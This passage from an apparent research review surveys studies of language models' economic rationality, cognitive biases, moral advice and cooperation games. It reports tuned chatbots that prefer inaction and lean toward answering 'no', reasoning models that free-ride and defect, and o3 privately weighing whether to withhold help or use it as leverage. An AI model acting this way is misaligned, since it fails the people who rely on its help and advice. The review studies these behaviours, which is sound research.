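A high score also doesn't guarantee sensible shopping. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested models in a mock online store with products identical except for price. GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper product 25.8% of the time when it was 1% cheaper, and 6.8% of the time when it was 10% cheaper. Models sometimes explained such choices by saying the difference was minimal or that they preferred the standard price. Missing a 1% discount would barely lower the efficiency index, since it wastes so little money.

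Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and risk. The models showed few or no circular preferences, and all of them were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Moving an investment to a different place in the list, or adding one that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another, but this rarely reversed a choice unless two options were almost tied. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a risk tolerance chosen in advance, so further training can determine which preferences a model is consistent about.

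Most of these budget tests are fairly easy because they involve only two goods. With two goods, any contradiction shows up when comparing two choices, but with three or more, a contradiction may appear only across a longer chain of choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analyzed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them were perfectly consistent, and the average score was 0.870. More choices and more goods create more opportunities for contradiction, so the lower score doesn't mean that these people were less rational than Chen and colleagues' participants. Andrews suggests giving models such harder tests, since they can answer far more questions than a person can.

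Perfectly consistent buyers can still help predict real ones. Aguiar and Kashaev took a forecasting model, which predicts sequences of numbers rather than words, and trained it further on simulated buyers who never contradicted themselves. Its errors in predicting real people's next 5 to 15 choices fell by 17% to 18%. Where people are nearly consistent, an idealized description of them may be a good starting point for predicting their choices.

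### The missing comparison with base models

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a base model, and nobody appears to have published budget-choice scores for the base and tuned versions of the same model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study had run these consistency tests on models trained with several newer methods of learning from human preferences.

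Such a comparison would need to measure more than consistency, because making a model's answers less varied can raise its consistency score whatever it chooses. Suppose a base model sometimes keeps all its points and sometimes splits them equally with a stranger. Each rule is consistent on its own, but switching between them can produce contradictions. Training the model to follow only one of the rules, selfish or fair, would raise its score to 1.

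## Reasoning errors that tuning removes and errors it adds

A logic puzzle has one correct answer, and psychologists often know which wrong answer people tend to give. Such puzzles can show whether a model reasons correctly, makes human mistakes or makes mistakes of its own. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that some of OpenAI's earlier models made the human mistakes more often than people do, but that ChatGPT mostly avoided them. Other researchers, however, have found biases that appear only after tuning.

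### A tempting wrong answer

The *cognitive reflection test* consists of short problems that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In one of Hagendorff and colleagues' versions, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave, and the task is to work out how long it takes to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day. The tempting answer is 30 days, half of 60.

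The researchers used 50 problems of this type and 50 of each of two others. One resembles the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) In the other, two machines make two widgets in two minutes, and people wrongly conclude that five machines need five minutes to make five widgets. The researchers gave the problems to ten OpenAI models and 455 people.

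| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the problems. Curie's correct answers were largely accidental, because repeating the most frequent number in the question solves the widget problems. Text-davinci-003 understood the problems well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, which GPT-4 avoided.

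Questions with a false assumption gave similar results. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. On 50 such questions, people gave the tempting answer 64% of the time and text-davinci-003 gave it 72% of the time. The share of replies that pointed out the mistake rose from 18% for text-davinci-003 to 74% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4.

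ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning before answering the reflection problems, but this explains only part of its success. When the researchers told the models to give the shortest possible answer, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and GPT-3.5's hardly changed.

Text-davinci-003 was already a tuned model, so the largest improvement came between two tuned models. OpenAI says it made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by training text-davinci-003 further for conversation, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain the improvement. Post-training in general therefore didn't remove the human mistakes, though something in ChatGPT's additional training may have.

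Hagendorff and colleagues called ChatGPT's behavior "hyperrational" in an earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). This behavior resembles the hyper-accuracy distortion, except that nobody had asked the models to imitate people. The researchers also ask whether a chatbot should let small mistakes pass, as people often do, or correct them to avoid spreading misinformation.

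### Solving a problem or recognizing it

Subtracting one unit from the total time solves every bat-type problem. When the researchers showed text-davinci-003 seven solved examples, its accuracy on these problems rose from 12% to 92%. ChatGPT may have seen enough similar problems in training to solve them without examples. Hagendorff and colleagues consider this likely for the reflection problems, but less likely for the questions with false assumptions, which are much more varied.

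Altering the problems can show how much a model relies on a familiar solution. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave altered problems to five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and told them to think step by step. In one original problem, the number of infected people in a city doubles daily and reaches the whole population in 6 days, so half are infected after 5 days.

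The researchers first changed only the numbers. If infections triple daily, for example, 1/27 of the population is infected three days before everyone is, because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. Average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 68.5% when they changed two numbers and to 53.1% when they changed all three.

They then kept the wording similar but changed the principle, so that infections rose by the same amount each day. The correct answer was now that half the population would be infected in half the time, which is the tempting wrong answer people give to the original problem when they miss the doubling. Accuracy fell to 12.5%, and each model treated more than 70% of the altered problems as if the growth were still exponential.

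OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did well when the researchers changed the numbers. But when they changed the principle in all three types of problem, its average accuracy was 10.0%, and 82.5% of its errors were the original problem's answer. The human comparison is weak because the participants were five researchers from the same laboratory, who each answered a fifth of the questions. They found the version with steady growth easier than the original, however.

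Somewhat newer models had similar difficulties. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals, but models did much worse than people on the altered versions. Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of five open models, solved fewer than half the puzzles.

Some collections of altered puzzles exaggerate the problem because their makers choose puzzles that models fail. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), contributors changed famous puzzles to make them trivial and were told to check that large models still gave the wrong answer. The failures are real, but such a collection can't show how common they are.

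Models have become much better at mathematics since these tests, so the newest ones may make fewer such mistakes. The results still affect how to interpret ChatGPT's 2023 scores, because a model can score 96% by recognizing a type of problem and applying the usual solution without checking whether it fits. Digital twins did something similar when they reproduced the published result of a famous organ-donation experiment, except that ChatGPT's remembered answer was correct instead of typically human.

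### Biases that appear after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is a more direct test of what tuning does. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, made such comparisons for three human biases:

- **Decoy effect:** This is another name for the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular.
- **Certainty effect:** Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.
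- **Belief bias:** People tend to accept an argument as logical when they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion, but it is invalid because the transparent gems might all be rubies.

The certainty effect is a contradiction even for someone who dislikes risk. Let u($3,000) and u($4,000) be the values a person places on the two prizes, and let winning nothing have a value of zero. Preferring a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 means u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. A person who maximized *expected value*, the average payoff weighted by probability, would choose the $4,000 gamble both times, because it is worth $3,200 rather than $3,000 in the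 first choice and $800 rather than $750 in the second.

Itzhak and colleagues calculated how much more often a model chose a target answer in the version of a question designed to cause the bias than in a neutral version. A model that chose the target 90% of the time in the biasing version and 70% in the neutral one would score 0.20. Positive scores indicate the human bias, and negative scores indicate its opposite. For belief bias, the target was the correct answer, and the neutral arguments used made-up words such as "zint" and "thade". A high score therefore means the model judged logic better when common knowledge pointed to the right answer than when the words were made up.

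The table gives each score before and after tuning.

| Bias | davinci → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favoring the more expensive product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy favoring the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
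| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

The certainty and belief scores rose in every pair, although the rise in T5's certainty score could be due to chance. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are the most informative, because text-davinci-003 may differ from davinci in more than its tuning.

More accurate models still showed biases. Among the three GPT-3 models, belief bias increased with accuracy on the logic questions. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, at 84%, and had less belief bias than the tuned GPT-3 models. But it still showed the certainty effect, and it had the strongest decoy effect when the decoy favored the more expensive product.

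A base model can score zero on a test of bias without being rational, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that tuning replaces human errors with correct reasoning. A model that ignores the question can't show a bias that depends on understanding it. In the decoy test, davinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Hagendorff and colleagues' smallest models likewise avoided the tempting answers only because they didn't understand the problems.

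A base model may already have some of the biases even if they don't appear in its answers. When Itzhak and colleagues gave the Mistral base model a few unrelated questions to show it the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other base models' scores stayed low, so an unfamiliar format can't explain all the results.

A follow-up study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, suggests that pretraining affects a model's biases more than the tuning data does. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's tuning data and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. On this account, a base model learns tendencies from human text, and tuning affects how strongly they appear. Post-training can make a model's errors more human, at least when the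 base model could hardly do the task.

### Chatbots that prefer to do nothing

Tuning can also exaggerate a human bias. *Omission bias* is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would lead to a better or equally good result. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a tuned version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

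In the second group of dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people, but in the first they preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Their altruism also depended on whether it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a question about a person who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in the job.

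The researchers also found a bias toward the word "no". Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", it first advises staying on the call and then advises helping.

Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed both biases in the models. The second used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, switching between "yes" and "no" wordings changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

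Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on human choices in psychology experiments, had neither. The Centaur result is important because the base model might have avoided the biases only by understanding the questions poorly, as davinci did with the decoys. It also suggests that the biases come from chatbot training rather than from further training in general. However, this evidence comes from only one family of models.

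Human raters could easily miss such a problem. Someone who reads one conversation may find "Don't quit" sensible advice, and would see the contradiction only after also reading the reply to the reversed question. Maier told Dolan that rating individual replies isn't enough to detect these biases and that developers should test for inconsistency with methods from cognitive psychology.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that small changes in format could also affect models' moral judgments, such as labeling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model's answer to a single version of a dilemma is therefore poor evidence of its moral views. Cheung and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly, so this objection applies less to their results.

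Newer models have a similar bias, but its size varies. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of dilemmas for *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its suffering. In the first version, the model must decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must decide whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

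| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Grok and Gemini more often chose to act in both versions, so a low rate of omission bias doesn't by itself mean that a model is consistent. Asking eight models to think step by step reduced their average rate of answering "no" to both versions from 30% to 14%, but raised their rate of answering "yes" to both from 6% to 14%.

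These rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to reveal omission bias and tested no people. In a random sample from their larger collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 8.3%, compared with 17.9% in the chosen dilemmas. "No" always means inaction in these questions, so the test also can't separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for saying "no".

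A reasoning model may be more likely to recommend action over inaction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, o1-mini recommended pulling the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save several, in 99.2% of replies, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. But the problem is widely discussed, so o1-mini could have been repeating a common answer.

### Less human but no closer to an ideal

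A model can move away from typical human answers without moving toward better ones, and the bias toward "no" is the clearest example. A payoff-maximizing agent, a kind person and a careful logician would each give the same advice however the question was worded, and people's advice changes little with wording. Tuning made Llama's advice depend more on wording, which made it less like people and less like any of the three ideals.

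Omission bias is harder to classify because some moral philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a principled person might often prefer to do nothing. But Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so such a principle is a less likely explanation.

The earlier bias tests contain other examples. Flan-T5 nearly always chose the more expensive of two products, but when the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, it sometimes chose that instead. People rarely make this mistake, and no theory of rational choice justifies it. In the follow-up study, tuning changed OLMo's belief score for valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32. The base model was already close to zero, so tuning gave it a larger bias, in the direction opposite to people's, although Itzhak and colleagues describe the change as a decrease in bias.

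Studies that count only correct answers or only human mistakes miss errors of this kind. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers to classic reasoning problems were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made typical human mistakes most often, in 21.7% of its answers. Only 8.3% of the answers from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters were human-like, even when the researchers counted logical, correct answers as human-like, so excessive rationality doesn't explain why that model simulates people badly.

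Models from 2025 can also overreact in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each decision had a neutral version and one with a detail that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number or a description in terms of losses instead of gains. A perfectly rational model would score zero, and positive scores would match the usual human bias.

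Every model's average score was negative, between −0.10 and −0.23. Only *anchoring*, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate toward it, clearly affected the models in the same direction as humans. Describing the same choice as a gain or a loss reliably had the opposite effect from the one it has on humans. Three other biases also leaned in the opposite direction, but those results are uncertain because each bias was tested with only five decisions. A model that recognized a well-known bias and overcorrected for it would produce negative scores, but other habits could too.

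More reasoning didn't make the models less sensitive to irrelevant details. The average effect of these details on GPT-5.1, ignoring direction, was 0.243 with reasoning off and 0.299 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. The other three model families showed no reliable improvement either. Telling models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five decisions where it was tested, but five are too few to be sure it helps in general.

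## Reasoning models in lotteries and cooperation games

Unlike most management decisions, a simple gamble has an answer that a model can calculate. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the gambles chosen by 20 language models with those chosen by 360 people and by an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected value. The leading reasoning models chose almost exactly as the agent would, while conversational models resembled neither the agent nor people. Two studies from 2025 found a related split in games about sharing, where several reasoning models kept points that conversational models gave away. Newer models fit that pattern less closely.

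### Three pairs of gambles

One choice is between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average, so the maximizing agent takes it, though many people would prefer the certain 3,500. In the loss version, the choice is between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The agent accepts the certain loss because the gamble would lose 4,000 on average.

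The whole experiment used three such pairs:

| Option A | Average value | Option B | Average value | Agent's choice for gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 | A |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 | A |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 | B |

Ge and colleagues varied how they presented each pair by swapping the order of the options, turning gains into losses, and either stating the odds or showing a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They asked for the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation. This gave 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times. For each version of a question, the researchers calculated how often a model chose a given option and correlated these shares with those of people and of the agent.

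| | Correlation with the maximizing agent |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5) | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

None of these models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models matched people less closely than the conversational ones did. But the prompts asked the models for their own choices, so the gap doesn't show that they failed to imitate people. Preferring a guaranteed 3,500 isn't a mistake either, since a person can reasonably dislike risk.

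The figure of 0.14 probably understates how well people judge gambles. Ge and colleagues think it arose because they chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The two options in the first pair differ by about 1% in average value, which few people would notice without a calculator. Three pairs are also too few to show how the models would handle gambles in general.

### Order, framing and past payoffs

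Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Conversational models also scored worse than people on consistency between gains and losses, which surprised the researchers.

People's good consistency score is less surprising given how it was calculated. Any difference between the share choosing option A for gains and the share choosing option B for losses lowered the score. The maximizing agent scores perfectly because it takes the 80% gamble for gains and the certain option for losses. But someone who takes the certain gain and then gambles to avoid the certain loss, a well-known human pattern, also switches options and so scores perfectly too. So does a group that splits evenly between the options both times. A cautious person who always takes the certain option gets the lowest possible score. People's good score therefore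 doesn't mean that they treated gains and losses as the agent does.

Replacing the stated odds with a list of past payoffs made all the leading models less like the agent and more like people. The change was large for conversational models and mostly moderate for reasoning models, which can still estimate the average from the list. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought conversational models closer to the agent, but asking for a mathematical one often helped less. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may respond to such a request by writing more without calculating better.

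### Mathematical training

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 differ in many ways besides reasoning. Open models allow a closer comparison, because some developers release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. Ge and colleagues compared three such pairs and summarized each model's choices with a formula:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The value of each option comes from the model's estimated attitude to risk and probability. β measures how closely the model's choices follow these values. If β is close to zero, the model chooses almost at random. At 1,000, the highest value of β the researchers allowed, it nearly always takes the option it values more. The table gives the estimates for gambles with stated odds.

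| Model | Version | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The exact figures are unreliable because several are at the limits the researchers set, but the direction is the same in every pair. The reasoning versions also correlated much more strongly with the maximizing agent. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups.

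Olmo's developers also released versions from each stage of post-training. The two kinds of Olmo already differed after the imitation stage, and neither the later preference training nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. This fits the idea that imitating worked solutions is enough to produce the maximizing choices.

Ge and colleagues mention only in an appendix that the conversational Olmo started from the reasoning version's imitation-stage checkpoint, so it had already been through the training that supposedly makes a model maximize. Further training for conversation seems to have weakened the effect. Perhaps a model maximizes only if it can calculate and habitually does so before it answers. The study included no base models, so it can't show how either version differs from a model without post-training.

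### When maximizing and sharing conflict

In a private gamble, nobody else wins or loses, so a kind person has no reason to object to maximizing the payoff. In the public goods game, kindness conflicts with maximizing one's own payoff, because each point contributed brings the group two points but returns only half a point to the giver.

Suppose four players each have 100 points and must either contribute them all or keep them all. The table shows one player's earnings.

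| Other players who contribute | Earnings if you contribute | Earnings if you keep your points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player earns 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them, whatever the others do, so a payoff-maximizing player doesn't contribute in a one-round game. But if all four players keep their points, each ends up with 100 instead of the 200 they would get if everyone contributed. A player who cares equally about everyone's earnings contributes, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total.

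Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play six games: this one, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game, and three games about punishment. They compared a conversational model with a reasoning model from each of four companies and ran each game 100 times per model. The prompts set no goal and described everything beyond the rules as uncertain.

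| Models (conversational → reasoning) | Dictator: average gift | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

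Cooperation rates all fell with reasoning, but by very different amounts. Claude cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the first place.

Li and Shirado had no human participants, but Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites reviews in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas and contributed 37.7% of their money in public goods games. Most of the conversational models were far above these rates and the reasoning models other than Claude were well below them, so reasoning moved these models past typical human behavior, from an ideal of cooperation toward one of self-interest.

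In the dictator game, giving less brought the models' average gifts closer to the human average. People give away a little over a quarter of the money, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 28%. But its gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 points out of 100, so it matched the human average but not the variation among people. A payoff-maximizing player would give nothing, which even o1 did in only 16% of its games.

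### Can thinking alone reduce cooperation?

The pairs of models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested a single model, GPT-4o, with different ways of answering the public goods question. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced its contributions by more than half. Thinking before answering can evidently lower cooperation in a model that wasn't specially trained to reason.

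The content of the steps may matter as much as their number. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The rules didn't require this, and a list that ended with the group's total might have led to a different choice.

Li and Shirado suggest that preference training makes models cooperative by default, while reasoning techniques have roots in competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test this explanation. Their title comes from a study in which people who decided faster contributed more, although researchers still debate what that result means.

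The reasoning models were also less likely to give up points to punish others in some of the games. When one participant took points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to penalize the taker 98% of the time and o1 did so 59% of the time. The lower rate is closer to the payoff-maximizing ideal, because the punisher gets nothing back. But DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100 of its games, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning didn't consistently reduce punishment.

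Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o players gained an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players gained 740. (These appear to be the points that contributions added to the whole group, which can't exceed 4 × 100 × 10 = 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points, but it earned less when all its partners did the same. The GPT-4o players in mixed groups began contributing less, and groups with two of each model started with a cooperation rate of 57.5% and ended below 50%.

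### A game with punishments and rewards

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would also pay to enforce cooperation over a longer period. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among that group's members.

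In one of the groups, members received 20 extra tokens that they could keep or use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another player one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If all seven players joined this group and contributed everything, each would earn 20 × 1.6 + 20 = 52 tokens per round. If they contributed nothing, each would earn 20 + 20 = 40.

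The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conversational | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conversational | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conversational | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Conversational | 13.7 | 0% |
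| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every conversational model contributed more than every reasoning model. Players whose cooperation declined over time were much more likely to justify their choices by citing the Nash equilibrium or the benefits of free riding. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff in a group without punishments. Yet players in o1-mini's games earned about 40 tokens per round, compared with 48 in GPT-4o's.

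By contrast, o3-mini contributed more when the researchers set it to reason at greater length. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, and 30% of o3-mini's high-effort choices were still free riding. But the trend doesn't support a simple rule that models share less when they reason more.

The comparison with humans also differs from the single-round one. Where people could choose a group with punishments, they contributed more than 90% of their tokens, compared with less than 40% in ordinary public goods games. They also punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, including Llama, which matched the human level of contributions.

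### Reasoning models from 2026

Newer evidence suggests that the maker of a model may matter more than whether it reasons. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For three pairs, Affonso compared versions with and without step-by-step thinking:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
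|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 31.0% | 36.6% |

In Affonso's games, thinking hardly changed cooperation in Claude or Gemini, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its conversational one. Li and Shirado, however, found that DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated. One possible reason for the difference is that most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, so a selfish player could gain by cooperating if the partner was likely to respond in kind.

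These pairs are better evidence than the overall ranking. Affonso lists GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro as models without thinking, although both normally reason before they answer. The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played against both language models and fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, some of which always cooperate.

The last round of a repeated game separates the two ideals most clearly. Before then, a selfish player may cooperate to avoid retaliation, but in the last round no one can retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso notes that this could reflect either a preference for cooperation itself or a failure to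 reason ahead to the end of the game.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar difference in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The models played against scripted partners of two kinds. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient toward defection, while extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which the researchers classify as reasoning models, cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

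In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini cooperated more often when the partner's face had shown friendly emotions. On this evidence, a model's ability to reason doesn't determine which of two conflicting ideals it follows.

These three models had average cooperation rates between 52% and 57%. The older conversational models in the study ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5, so cooperation did not generally fall sharply between generations, as it did from GPT-4o to o1. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as reasoning. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but did not ask this of the older models in the main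 runs.

The newer models did show a better grasp of the rules. In a *harmony game*, cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, so an ideal maximizer and an ideally generous player would both cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner's behavior, while the newer ones cooperated every time.

An average cooperation rate near 55% in de Melo and colleagues' study is not enough to show that a model plays like a human, because the average depends heavily on how many of the scripted partners are generous. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rate for people, who cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner. But people's cooperation fell to 28.5% when their partners kept changing, while most of the open models in the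 human comparison stayed highly cooperative. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions.

Reasoning models also differ in what they write before acting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined private reasoning in a task where models could help others at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 considered withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

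### Long games and earlier stages of training

The kind of reasoning a model does may explain some of these differences. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play each other for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the players were shown more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown two earlier rounds, but in only 21% when shown 80. Preventing the models from writing out their reasoning often made the decline smaller.

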